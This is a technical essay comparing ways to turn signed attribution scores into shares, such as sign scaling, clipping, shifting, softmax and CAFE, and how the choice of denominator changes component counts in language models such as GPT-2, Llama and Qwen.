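Some uses need scores to be on a common scale but not to sum to one. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) test attribution methods on networks whose weights they set by hand, so they know which pixels matter. One network counts the pixels of each colour in an image and picks the most common one. Pixels of the winning colour have a true value of +1, pixels of the other foreground colours −1, and background pixels 0.

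To compare scores with these values, Zhang and colleagues divide each positive score by the largest positive score and each negative score by the absolute value of the lowest negative score. In the running example, this gives 100%, 50%, −100% and −25%. This preserves signs and the ratios within each group, but the strongest score in each group always becomes 100% or −100%. The score of −4 therefore looks as strong as the score of +6, and a score of −0.4 would too if it were the lowest negative score. Bach and colleagues divide all the scores in their heatmaps by the largest absolute value, which gives 100%, 50%, −67% and −17% and keeps the two groups comparable.

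Scaling by sign can also distort one of the test's measures, precision, which is the fraction of the total absolute score that falls on relevant pixels. Suppose two relevant pixels have scores of +6 and +3, and two background pixels have scores of −0.01 each. On a shared scale, precision is almost 100%. After scaling by sign, the relevant pixels have scores of +1 and +0.5 and the background pixels −1 each, so precision falls to 1.5/3.5, or 43%.

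Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, passed their test when they ignored the signs but failed when they tested each sign separately. It located the relevant pixels but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Such sign errors leave absolute shares unchanged, but they put parts in the wrong group, which changes the split shares of other parts in both groups.

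DeepSHAP may have failed partly because Zhang and colleagues used black as the reference colour, although the true background was dark grey. Another method, integrated gradients, failed the test with black and passed with the correct grey.

### Dividing by the positive mass alone

Chen and colleagues divide every token score, whatever its sign, by the positive mass. In the running example, this gives 67%, 33%, −44% and −11%. The positive shares sum to 100% and the negative shares to −N/P, or −56%, so readers can see that the opposition is a little more than half as strong as the support. If the negative scores shrink tenfold, their shares shrink tenfold too.

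The shares are proportional to the scores, and each share has the same sign as its score because the denominator is never negative. But the shares sum to T/P, here 44%, and negative shares have no lower limit when P is small. For example, with scores of +1 and −4, the negative share is −400%. When the net total is positive, P is larger than N, so no share can fall below −100%. The method is therefore safest for explaining an output that the model favours.

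Chen and colleagues also apply it to an output that a model should not predict. In a typical prompt, Alice and Bob go to a store and Bob gives a drink to someone not yet named, so the next word should be "Alice". The researchers score each token by its effect on the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice". The table shows the average shares of the two mentions of "Bob" over 100 such prompts, for five sizes of the Pythia language model.

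| Parameters | First mention | Second mention |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 26.2% | 1.5% |
| 410 million | 48.8% | −18.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 41.3% | −39.6% |
| 2.8 billion | 35.1% | 3.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 33.9% | −29.3% |

The first mention supports repeating the name in every model, while the second opposes it in three of the five. This fits earlier evidence that the second mention triggers heads that suppress the repeated name. The denominator affects the sizes of the shares but not their signs. The second mention's share is weaker in the largest model than in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which could mean either that the second mention opposes repetition less or that the total support is greater. Publishing P for each model would show which.

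### Cancellation inside the model

All these rules start with one signed score per part, so they miss any effects that cancelled inside the model before the attribution method produced the score. *CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by giving each input feature separate scores for its positive and negative influence.

Their example is a network that computes the XNOR function, which is 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. A network of this kind can be written as

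y = 1 − max(0, x_1 − x_2) − max(0, x_2 − x_1)

At the input (1, 1), the two features cancel inside both brackets, and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. With (0, 0) as the reference input, LRP, integrated gradients and the other methods that Dejl and colleagues compared return zero for both features. P, N, T and G are all zero, so none of the shares is defined. But both features matter, because changing either one to 0 changes the output to 0.

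CAFE gives each feature a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 1, and gives the bias a score of +1. Each feature therefore has half of the features' support and half of their opposition. The scores are also complete, because the features' support of 2, minus their opposition of 2, plus the bias of 1, equals the output.

CAFE carries a positive and a negative total forward through the network. A negative influence multiplied by a negative weight joins the positive total. At each activation function, the method estimates how much of each total reaches the output. The user sets a constant c between 0 and 1 to control how much the method counts effects that cancelled. At c = 0 it counts only effects visible in the neuron's output, and at c = 1 it also counts in full the effects that the positive or negative inputs would have had alone. A backward pass then divides the final totals among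 the features.

In a revised version of *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define a conflict score as the smaller of the features' positive and negative totals. In the running example, this score would be 5, the amount of support that the opposition cancels. They also estimate that 49% of neurons in their simpler networks and 30% in their transformers are involved in conflicts that gradient-based methods miss. The estimate counts neurons that are inactive despite having non-zero inputs.

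To test CAFE, Dejl and colleagues generated data in which some features cancel others and the correct scores can be calculated. In the simplest case, CAFE's typical error was 0.35 at c = 1, compared with 1.59 for the best alternative and 3.27 for CAFE at c = 0. This benchmark favours CAFE because it contains the kind of conflict CAFE is designed to detect. On real data, where the correct scores are unknown, CAFE generally predicted the effects of changing the inputs better at c = 0.5 than at c = 1. In both experiments, they subtracted each feature's negative score from its positive score before measuring performance, so the results don't directly test the separate scores. Dejl and colleagues also note that nobody has yet studied whether the separate scores help users understand a model.

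CAFE can also report conflicting effects that could never occur. The function max(0, −max(0, 1 − x)) is zero for every x, yet at x = 1 and c = 1 CAFE gives the input a score of +1 and the bias a score of −1. CAFE processes one neuron at a time, so it can't account for a later neuron that blocks both effects.

The choice of c can completely change the split shares. Dejl and colleagues give an example with two inputs and a smooth activation function called GELU.

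| c | Positive scores | Negative scores | P | N | Net total, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.16 | 0.05, 0 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 49.16, 0.16 | 0.05, 49.16 | 49.32 | 49.21 | 0.11 |

The first input's share of the support rises from 0% to 99.7%, although the model, the input and the net total stay the same. Readers can't explain the difference from P and N alone, so anyone who publishes split shares of CAFE scores also needs to state the value of c.

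## Clipping, shifting and softmax

Split shares give readers two sets of percentages. To get a single set with no negative numbers, people often change the scores before dividing. The proof about shared denominators doesn't rule this out. Clipping replaces every negative score with zero. Shifting subtracts the lowest score from all the scores. Softmax replaces each score with its exponential.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
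|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | +6 | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| Clipped score | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share after clipping** | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Shifted score | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| **Share after shifting** | 50% | 35% | 0% | 15% |
| Exponential | 403 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| **Share after softmax** | 95% | 5% | 0.004% | 0.09% |

### Clipping

Clipped shares are the support half of the split shares, without the opposition half. A reader who sees only 67% and 33% can't tell whether anything counted against the output, let alone whether the opposition outweighed the support.

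This loss matters most when the model rejects something. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov et al., 2026) tested maps that explain why a detector judges a product photo to be AI-generated. One of its measures is the fraction of a map's total positive score that lies inside the edited region. An early version of the detector judged 96 of 100 edited photos to be real. To understand such a verdict, a reader needs the evidence against "generated", which clipping removes. If a map has no positive scores, its clipped shares are undefined.

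Clipping works better for locating an object. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) compares maps for two image classifiers. One version subtracts the average score over all classes at each location, and another also clips the result. Clipping made the maps sparser and concentrated them on the target object, but it also discarded information about the image, because the negative scores it removed could mark regions belonging to competing classes.

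The shares also depend on whether clipping comes before or after adding up the patch scores. Suppose one object in a picture covers two patches scoring +6 and −4, and another covers two patches scoring +3 and −1. Clipping the patch scores first gives the objects 67% and 33%. Adding up each object's patch scores first gives both objects +2, so each gets 50%.

### Shifting

If m is the lowest of n scores, shifting gives part i the share

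(a_i − m) / (T − n·m)

In the running example, the denominator is 4 + 4 × 4 = 20. Part 4 lowered the output but gets 15% of the credit, because it lowered the output less than part 3 did. The part with the lowest score always gets a share of zero, even if that score is positive, like the +1 in a set of +6, +3, +4 and +1.

Shifting also gives a share to a part with no effect whenever another part has a negative score. If the running example had 45 more parts that all scored exactly zero, shifting would raise each of them to 4. Together they would have 180 of the new total of 200, or 90%, and part 1's share would fall from 50% to 5%.

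One low score changes every other share. If part 3's score fell from −4 to −14, the shares would become 40%, 34%, 0% and 26%. If it fell further, the other three parts would approach a third each. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in maps that score the regions of an image. The usual method, min-max normalisation, subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range. When one region had an exceptionally low value, the subtraction raised the values of all the other regions, and the predicted box covered almost the whole image.

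Kim and colleagues measured how accurately the basic mapping method located birds. Its average accuracy was 61.1% with min-max normalisation, 62.4% when they divided by the highest value without subtracting anything, and 64.3% when they subtracted a low percentile instead of the minimum. With a second training method, the figures were 60.6%, 65.4% and 67.9%. Skipping the subtraction made one method slightly less accurate.

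Min-max normalisation is still used. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies it to maps of the image regions that match a location. The rescaling does little harm if viewers only look for the brightest area. But a medium brightness may represent a score of zero, so viewers can't read a region's brightness as its contribution.

### Softmax and the units of the scores

Softmax gives part i the share

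e^(βa_i) / Σ_j e^(βa_j)

where β is a positive constant that controls how strongly the shares respond to differences between scores. The table above uses β = 1. Dividing all the scores by 10 has the same effect as setting β to 0.1, and the shares become 38%, 28%, 14% and 19%. Part 3, which did most to lower the output, now has a seventh of the credit.

The shares therefore depend on the units. If the scores in the running example are log-odds in nats, part 1 gets 95%. Converting them to bits multiplies each score by 1.44, which raises part 1's share to 99%. The effect can be much larger. Suppose two features add $40,000 and $39,900 to a predicted house price. With scores in dollars, the exponentials differ by a factor of e^100, so the first feature gets almost 100%. With scores in thousands of dollars, the shares are 52% and 48%.

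*On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues, 2018) compares rules by how the shares respond to multiplying every score by a constant and to adding a constant to every score. Dividing by the sum gives the same shares after multiplication but not after addition, while softmax gives the same shares after addition but not after multiplication. Softmax therefore gives shares of 27% and 73% both to scores of 100 and 101 and to scores of 0 and 1. As attribution scores, 100 and 101 mean that two parts had almost equal effects, while 0 and 1 mean that one part did nothing and the other did everything.

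Shifting and softmax both produce the same shares when a constant is added to every score. This makes sense for logits, where only the differences affect the model's choice, but attribution scores have a meaningful zero. For example, both methods give the scores +6, +3, −4 and −1 the same shares as +10, +7, 0 and +3, although in the second set no part opposes the output and the net total is 20 instead of 4.

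Despite this, fixed settings are common. *ANML* (2026), which combines gradient-based quality scores with external signals such as reputation, converts both to weights with softmax and keeps the constant at 1 throughout. How much softmax compresses extreme values, which is one of its stated advantages, also depends on the units. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, one part's share can be at most e ≈ 2.7 times another's, whereas scores between 0 and 10 allow a ratio of about 22,000.

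### Why softmax seems to be the only answer

Riday and colleagues give the strongest argument for softmax. They study how to divide a member's standing among groups with signed numbers, and prove that softmax is the only rule for this problem that meets the first five requirements below. The sixth requirement makes β positive. A group's "weight" here means its value just before the final division, such as e^(βa).

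| Requirement | Meaning | Suitable for attribution scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in the numbers cause small changes in the shares | Yes |
| Validity | Every share is above zero, and the shares sum to 1 | No, because a part may have no effect |
| Independence | The ratio of two groups' shares doesn't depend on which other groups are present | Yes |
| Value sufficiency | A group's weight depends only on its own number, through the same function for every group | Yes |
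| Decomposability | The weight for x + y is the weight for x times the weight for y | No, because merged scores add |
| Monotonicity | Stronger evidence for a group raises its share | Yes |

The proof starts with independence and value sufficiency. Together they imply that each group has a weight u(a), and that its share is this weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Decomposability then requires

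u(x + y) = u(x) · u(y)

so u(2) is u(1)², u(3) is u(1)³, and so on. Continuity fills in the values between, which leaves only exponentials, u(a) = e^(βa). With β = 0, every group would have the same share, and with a negative β, the lowest number would get the largest share. Monotonicity rules out both cases. The proof covers members who belong to at least two groups and have one group whose evidence can vary separately from the rest.

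Decomposability excludes many functions that would otherwise qualify, including u(a) = e^a + 1. Riday and colleagues describe it as a modelling choice, inspired by the way independent pieces of evidence multiply in probability theory. For attribution scores, the natural requirement is that weights add when parts merge, which leads back to net shares.

The difference shows up when a researcher splits a part. If a researcher split part 1 in the running example into two parts scoring +3 each, the model and its output would stay the same, but softmax with β = 1 would give the two parts 33% each, or 66% together, compared with 95% for the undivided part.

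Requiring every share to be positive is reasonable in the original problem. In one of Riday and colleagues' examples, a legislator's numbers for three committees are +0.9, +0.1 and −0.15, and softmax with β = 1 gives shares of 56%, 25% and 19%. The legislator sits on the third committee, so it makes sense to assign some standing there. There is no similar reason to give a word that lowered a film review's rating a share of the credit for a high rating.

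Riday and colleagues' scale invariance is also weaker than the name suggests, because it lets β change with the units. If every number doubles, halving β restores the original shares. They acknowledge that softmax with a fixed β is not scale invariant. Another requirement makes β the same for every member, but no requirement determines its size, and they chose 1 for their example.

A researcher could make the shares independent of the units by calculating β from the scores, for instance as 1 divided by their average absolute value. In the running example, that average is 3.5, and the shares would be 62%, 26%, 4% and 8% in any units. But each part's weight would then depend on all the other scores, and Riday and colleagues reject such a rule because it violates value sufficiency. Softmax therefore cannot both meet their requirements and be independent of the units.

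### Four treatments compared on human gaze

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* tests clipping, shifting and softmax on the same data. It uses 18 images from a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide. In one, a boy sits with a cake and several toys. People who hear "The boy will eat the" look at the cake before anyone mentions it. They have less reason to do so if the verb is "move", because the boy could move any of the objects.

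The study tests whether attribution scores from CLIP models show the same pattern. A CLIP model, trained to match images with captions, measures how similar an image and a text are. An attribution method divides this similarity into signed scores, one for each pair of a word or word fragment and an image patch. The researchers add up each patch's scores for the words so far, convert these totals to shares, and add up the shares inside a box around each object. The target preference is the target object's share minus the average share of the other objects.

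Before the sentence names the cake, target preference is predicted to be higher after "eat" than after "move". The table shows this difference for four models and four treatments of the scores.

| Treatment | Models with a significant effect | Estimated effect in each model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | +0.23, −0.83, −0.15, −4.42 |
| Clipping | 4 of 4 | +0.26, +0.23, +0.26, +0.32 |
| Shifting | 3 of 4 | +0.21, +0.10, +0.22, +0.26 |
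| Softmax | 2 of 4 | +0.001, +0.001, +0.001, +0.002 |

With clipping, the effect averaged 27 percentage points across the four models. It fell to 3 points at the noun, as expected, because both sentences have named the cake by then. The researchers conclude that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative, for this task.

### Are the negative scores uninformative?

The results for shifting count against that conclusion. Shifting keeps the differences between negative scores, yet in the three models where both methods showed the effect, the evidence was stronger with shifting. The p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such a result, were 0.006, below 0.001 and below 0.001 with shifting, and 0.011, 0.010 and 0.002 with clipping. Clipping showed the effect in only one more model, where its p-value was 0.007 and shifting's was 0.103.

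The untreated scores are a poor test of whether negative scores help, because they also differ in scale from the treated scores. If part 1 of the running example is the target object, its untreated preference is 6 − (3 − 4 − 1)/3 = 6.67. Shifting adds 4 to every score, which leaves the preference at 10 − (7 + 0 + 3)/3 = 6.67. Only the division by 20 changes it, to 33 percentage points.

The study's appendix defines shifting for whole objects, without dividing by the sum. On that definition, shifting would give the same results as no treatment. The results differ greatly, so the calculation must have included another step, most likely the division that the main text describes for clipping. In that case, the difference between zero and three successful models comes entirely from the division. Without it, images with large scores dominate the average.

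The softmax results raise a further doubt about the untreated ones. Effects of 0.001 or 0.002 imply that the scores entering softmax differed very little. Softmax is almost linear for such small differences, so its estimates should follow the same pattern as the untreated ones, only smaller. But three of the four untreated estimates have the opposite sign to their softmax counterparts. Some undocumented rescaling of the untreated scores could explain this.

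A fairer comparison would keep the signed scores and vary only the denominator. The study reports neither net shares nor absolute shares. Dividing the signed scores by the gross total would give part 1 a preference of 6.67/14, or 48 percentage points. That calculation uses every negative score and has a stable denominator.

The researchers also judged the treatments by whether they produced the expected effect, using the same 18 images as the main analysis. The effect under clipping remains significant after allowing for the four treatments, since multiplying its p-values by four gives a maximum of 0.044, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But a treatment can match human gaze better without describing the model more accurately, and only new images could show whether clipping's advantage is real.

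The researchers excluded a fifth model from the comparison because its target objects already had negative scores when the verb began. They attribute this to a fault in that model or in their processing. Clipping would have hidden the problem by setting those scores to zero. With this model included, clipping would probably have succeeded in four of the five models.

The negative scores may also reflect how the model really behaves. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) applied the same attribution method to a CLIP model with the same design and a similar source of training data. The highest-scoring patch was inside the named object's box in only 54% of cases, compared with 79% for OpenAI's model. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) found that CLIP models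 of several designs often give the background higher scores than the object.

Moeller and colleagues also provide direct evidence that negative scores carry information. They chose images with at least two different objects and scored the word for each object against both objects' boxes. The score was positive for the correct object in 97.1% of cases and negative for the other object in 65.6%, so the signs are informative but imperfect. When they replaced an object's name in 100 captions with a plausible but wrong one, the score for that object's box fell in 95.2% of cases.

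Attribution scores for text can also be negative. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) examines models that measure the similarity of two sentences and finds that 38% of the scores at one internal layer are negative. In one example, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence and lowers its similarity to the other sentence.

Clipping may still be the right choice for predicting gaze. Looking time can't be negative, so people might ignore both an object that contradicts the sentence and one that is irrelevant to it. Even then, the negative scores could still describe the model correctly. To test whether clipping suits gaze, researchers could measure positive and negative scores separately, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) does when it compares image maps with regions marked by experts. If people looked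 less at objects with strongly negative scores than at objects with scores near zero, clipping would discard information about gaze as well as about the model.

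## How far the choice of denominator changes a result in language models

In the running example, changing the total moves part 1's share from 150% to 43%. A language model has tens of thousands of parts whose positive and negative scores almost balance, so the choice of total can change a result much more. Oskin measured this effect by counting the components that account for 90% of a prediction.

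The components are individual MLP units and attention channels. A channel is one of the 64 numbers that an attention head produces at each position. Oskin's main model has GPT-2 Small's architecture and contains 46,080 of these components. Direct logit attribution gives each component a signed score for the predicted token.

### Three counts of the same prediction

Each count is the number of components, taken from the top of a ranked list, needed for their summed scores to reach 90% of a total. That total is T for the net count, P for the positive count and G for the absolute count. The three counts differ in the running example.

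| Count | Order of the parts | Running sum | Stopping point | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net | +6, +3, −1, −4 | 6 | 90% of T = 3.6 | 1 |
| Positive | +6, +3, −1, −4 | 6, 9 | 90% of P = 8.1 | 2 |
| Absolute | 6, 4, 3, 1 | 6, 10, 13 | 90% of G = 12.6 | 3 |

Oskin applied the counts to 115 predictions. Each was the main model's top choice, with a probability of at least 30%.

| Count | Median number of components | Fraction of the model |
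|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive | 11,974 | 26% |
| Absolute | 23,971 | 52% |

Every row uses the same predictions and scores. By changing only the total, a researcher could report that a typical prediction depends on a few dozen components or on half the model.

Oskin's formula doesn't specify the order in which components are added for the absolute count, but the results show that it must be by the size of their scores. The positive and negative scores have almost the same total size, so covering 90% of both should take about twice as many components as covering 90% of the positive scores. The absolute count, 23,971, is almost exactly twice the positive count, 11,974. If the order went from most positive to most negative, the largest negative scores would come last and the count would include nearly the whole model.

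The larger totals are commonly used. Ameisen and colleagues rank the edges of their attribution graphs by absolute value. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses the positive total to study how a negation in the prompt changes a model's answer. Of 353,280 neurons, the top 1% account for 39.7% of the positive attribution score and the top 10% for 75.5%, so reaching 90% takes more than 35,000 neurons. Restoring only 256 selected neurons to the values they have without the negation raised the original answer's log-probability by 4.05 nats. It also shifted the normalised gap between the original and the new answer by 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. A few neurons can therefore have a large effect even when it takes a very large number to account for most of the positive total.

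### Other models

Oskin repeated the counts on twelve models from other developers. Six of them appear here.

| Model | Parameters | Net count | Absolute count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125 million | 31 | 3,291 | 106 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 81 | 21,390 | 264 |
| Gemma-3 | 1 billion | 208 | 66,695 | 321 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 162 | 122,212 | 752 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 330 | 194,783 | 590 |
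| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 191 | 210,394 | 1,102 |

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. A prediction in Llama-3.2 involves fewer components than one in the smaller Gemma-3 by the net count, but almost twice as many by the absolute count. The order of Mistral and Qwen2.5 also reverses.

OPT has by far the smallest ratio and is the only one of the twelve with the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs. Oskin also trained a ReLU model, which had a net count of 32 and an absolute count of 3,133. Its net count is 40% lower than that of the main model, which uses GELU, but its absolute count is 87% lower. Much of this difference is probably because units that output zero add nothing to any total.

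The counts also depend on how finely a researcher divides the model. When Oskin treated each attention head in the main model as one component instead of 64, the net count fell from 53 to 24, and attention's share of the counted components rose from 27% to 45%.

### How much cancels

The three counts differ so much because most of the scores cancel. Oskin measures cancellation by dividing the negative mass N by the net total T, which gives 5/4 in the running example. The median ratio is 20 in the main model and 7 across all eighteen models in the study, six of which Oskin trained.

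The paper's abstract instead compares the mass that opposes the predicted token with "the mass carrying it". The introduction makes clear that this phrase refers to the net total, T. If it meant the positive mass, P, then N would be seven times P, and the typical net total would be negative. Other figures in the paper are also consistent with the net total. For tokens that lost to another candidate, N was 0.86 to 0.96 times P, which makes it about 6 to 24 times T.

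When N is 20T, P is 21T and G is 41T, so the retained fraction r is 1/41, or 2.4%. The counts differ by even more than the totals because scores get smaller further down the ranking. The components in the absolute count must add up to 41 times as much as those in the net count, and their average score is one eleventh as large, so there are about 41 × 11 ≈ 450 times as many of them.

Scores also cancel on the way into a component. Oskin divides a component's net input among the earlier components that supply it, and the resulting net shares can be very large. In one example, a model with an experimental type of MLP unit predicts the word "we". An attention channel that contributes to this prediction gets 431% of its net input from an earlier attention channel and 178% from an MLP unit, so its other sources must add up to −509%.

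In the main model, about a dozen sources are enough to reach 90% of a component's net input, but reaching 90% of the sum of absolute inputs takes many thousands. For a third of the components that Oskin traced, the net input is zero or negative, so the count based on net input is undefined.

A single component's effects can also cancel across prompts. *AtP* (2024), which develops a fast method for locating the components behind a behaviour, defines a cancellation ratio for each component:

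1 − |Σ I| / Σ |I|

Here I is the component's effect on one pair of prompts, and the sums run over all the pairs. The ratio equals 1 − r, with r calculated over prompt pairs instead of parts. The effects often cancelled across pairs, so the researchers average their absolute values.

### Removing the top components

Oskin supports the net count by showing that the components at the top of its ranking matter. Removing the top 128 components from the main model changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%. Changing the median prediction required removing 32 components in the main model and between 8 and 64 in the twelve outside models.

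Oskin also compared ranking by signed score with ranking by absolute value, using specificity as the measure. Specificity is the fall in the predicted token's logit divided by the average change in the other logits.

| Components removed | Ranked by signed score | Ranked by size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

The signed ranking does better at every size, largely because ranking by absolute value also selects components with large negative scores, and removing those tends to raise the logit. In the running example, the two largest scores by absolute value are +6 and −4. If the effects add up, removing both parts lowers the output by only 2, while removing the parts scoring +6 and +3 lowers it by 9. Nikankin and colleagues found that selecting edges by absolute value alone causes a similar problem in circuits.

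These results are good evidence for ranking by signed score, but they don't show that the net total is the right place to stop. The positive count uses the same ranking and includes the same first 53 components, but continues to 11,974, so a test of the first 128 can't show which stopping point is right.

Removing components can give a count that doesn't depend on a total. For each prediction, Oskin removed components in ranked order until the prediction changed, which took a median of 13 components. For 27% of predictions, removing every component in the net count did not change the answer.

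The scores also overstate the effect of removal. If they were accurate, removing a group of components would lower the predicted token's logit by the sum of the group's scores. The actual fall was 42% of that sum for 4 components, 50% for 16 and 47% for 64. The remaining components made up the difference because their outputs changed when their inputs did. Removing a group with 90% of the net total would therefore lower the logit by less than 90%.

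However, changes in a raw logit can be misleading, because removing components shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation then enlarges all the logits. In GPT-2, the measured effect of removal even has the wrong sign. Oskin therefore generally measures damage by the predicted token's lead over its closest competitor. On the main model, the two measures rarely differ in sign.

*Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) makes the same comparison in a different architecture, which builds each prediction from weighted vectors for the possible senses of the words in the text. The weights can be negative, and negative weights make up 45% of the total absolute weight. In versions that combine these vectors linearly, the scores matched the effects of removal to numerical precision. In a version with an MLP, the median score was wrong by 43–48%. This suggests that the shortfall in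 Oskin's models comes from their nonlinear layers rather than the mixture of signs.

The Backpack study also found that a few parts can matter greatly even when the scores largely cancel. Removing the ten highest-scoring combinations of word sense and position lowered the correct token's log-probability by 3.7 nats, compared with 0.01 for removing ten random combinations. Keeping only the top ten lowered it by 1.2 nats, compared with 7.8 for keeping only ten random ones.

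### Keeping only the top components

A stricter test keeps only the components in the net count and sets all others at that position to zero. In this test on GPT-2, the net count had a median of 69 components, and the model still predicted the same token in 50% of cases. Keeping the top 130 components raised this to 64%, while keeping 130 random ones gave 4%. Keeping 2,048 components instead of none raised the rate by 93 percentage points. Components beyond the 90% mark therefore still help to produce the prediction.

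The results also depend on what replaces the missing outputs. In the main model, keeping only the counted components preserved 33% of predictions when the other components' outputs were replaced with zeros. This fell to 5% when they were replaced with each component's average output, and to 3% with its output on another input. Zeros make the test easier because they remove both the opposition to the predicted token and the support for its rivals.

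These failures are not direct evidence against the net total, because the components in the count depend on input from earlier components, which get no credit for supplying it. Oskin traced these earlier components by following 90% of each MLP unit's net input backwards, then repeating this for the units found at each step. In the main model, this expanded the typical set from 53 components to 736, or 1.6% of the model.

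The procedure repeatedly divides by net totals. Doing this without a floor made Chen and colleagues' rankings no better than chance. Oskin uses the shares only to select suppliers and doesn't multiply them along a path, so the errors don't compound in the same way. Removing the expanded set changed 98% of predictions, compared with 9% for a random set of the same size.

Oskin also searched directly for small sets of components that could reproduce a prediction with all other components set to zero. The median set size was 8 in the main model and ranged from 2 to 16 across the twelve outside models. The main model's median covers 115 of 150 predictions, because Oskin left out those that the model could make with no components and those for which the search failed.

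Eight random components never reproduced a prediction, and the eight highest-scoring ones did so in only 7% of cases. The small sets don't seem to result from replacing the missing components with zeros. When a second version of the search used a simple linear estimate of each layer's usual output in place of zeros, the median set had 18 components instead of 16.

The search is good evidence that a very small set of components can be enough to produce a prediction. But it tests whether the model gives the same answer, which doesn't depend on T, P or G. It also shows that a component's having a large net share is different from its being able to produce the token. For a fifth of predictions, searches from two different starting points found sets with no component in common, so there may be no single set of responsible components to divide the credit among.

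### Where to stop counting

The 53 components in the net count add up to 90% of T, but when P is 21T, that is only 0.9/21, or about 4%, of the positive mass. Leaving out the other 96% amounts to assuming that the opposition cancels it. The scores alone don't determine which positive contributions cancel. In the running example, the net count keeps part 1 and leaves out part 2. But the 5 units of opposition could just as well cancel 5 of part 1's 6 units, leaving +1 from part 1 and +3 from part 2.

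Oskin points out that the net count hardly depends on the 90% threshold. Across five models, it was only 16–25% higher at 99% of T. The count is stable even though many supporting components remain on the list. For a count of 53, reaching 99% takes another 8 to 13 components, each adding about 1% of T, compared with an average of 1.7% for the first 53. If the count continued past T, the running sum would climb to about 21T before the negative scores brought it back down.

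Oskin's comparison of the predicted token with competing tokens makes a stronger case for the net total. In six models, the losing token had 94–99% as much positive mass as the predicted token, but only 63–84% as much net total. A random token had a net total of about zero. Positive mass is therefore a very weak indicator of which token the model will choose, and the net total is a better one.

Even so, the losing token's net total is more than half the winner's. To explain why one token beat the other, a researcher could score the difference between their logits, which is only about 16–37% of T. Many of the components that account for 90% of T may support both tokens and so would matter less to the difference.

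#### Is the opposition a rival circuit?

Oskin justifies setting the opposing mass aside by arguing that it isn't a rival circuit working against a particular token. To test this, Oskin used the earlier pairs of contexts that end in the same four tokens, and compared the opposition to the losing token with the opposition to another of the model's top fifty candidates and to a random token.

| Model | N/P, losing token | N/P, other candidate | N/P, random token |
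|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The losing token faced no more opposition, relative to its support, than the other candidate did. The opposition was also widely spread. In the main model, 26% of all components accounted for 90% of it, the same share as when Oskin randomly shuffled the signs of the scores. Removing the eight most negative components raised the losing token's logit by 0.3 in the main model and 1.6 in GPT-2. The same operation raised the other candidate's logit by 0.0 in the main model and 1.8 in GPT-2.

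This is good evidence that most of the opposition to a losing token is general. However, the counts are for the winning token, and the test doesn't measure opposition to that token. The test also doesn't cover the 96% of positive mass that the net count leaves out. Winners and losers have almost equal positive mass, which suggests that much of this support is general too, but equal totals could come from different components.

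In the main model, about three quarters of both the positive and the negative mass comes from the components' average outputs, which don't depend on the text. The fraction is half in GPT-2 and a quarter in the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models. Scoring each component relative to its average output would remove this constant part, so the size of the gross total depends partly on the reference value. Oskin repeated the comparison without the constant part and reached the same conclusions.

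The constant part can also make the net count very small, even when the prediction involves many more components. In a version of the main model trained from a different random start, four attention channels produced large, almost constant outputs. The net count fell to one or two components, and T was negative for 39% of the pairs. Without the constant part, the count was 94 and T was negative for 3% of the pairs.

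Opposition can also come from a specific mechanism in the model, such as the heads that suppress repeated names. Chen and colleagues compared prompts that repeat a name with matched prompts that contain three different names. With every attribution method they tested, the second mention of a name contributed less to predicting that name than the corresponding unrepeated name contributed to its own prediction.

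*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) uses gradient-based attribution to trace how a multilingual model refuses a request. In layer 18, the feed-forward block adds 9.5 to the score for refusing, but attention cancels most of this by subtracting 8.9. All the other layers contribute almost nothing. The researchers treat the opposing attention as part of the mechanism. A count based on the net total of about 0.6 would leave it out, because the feed-forward block alone exceeds that total. Yet if the effects are additive, the total would be about sixteen times as large without attention.
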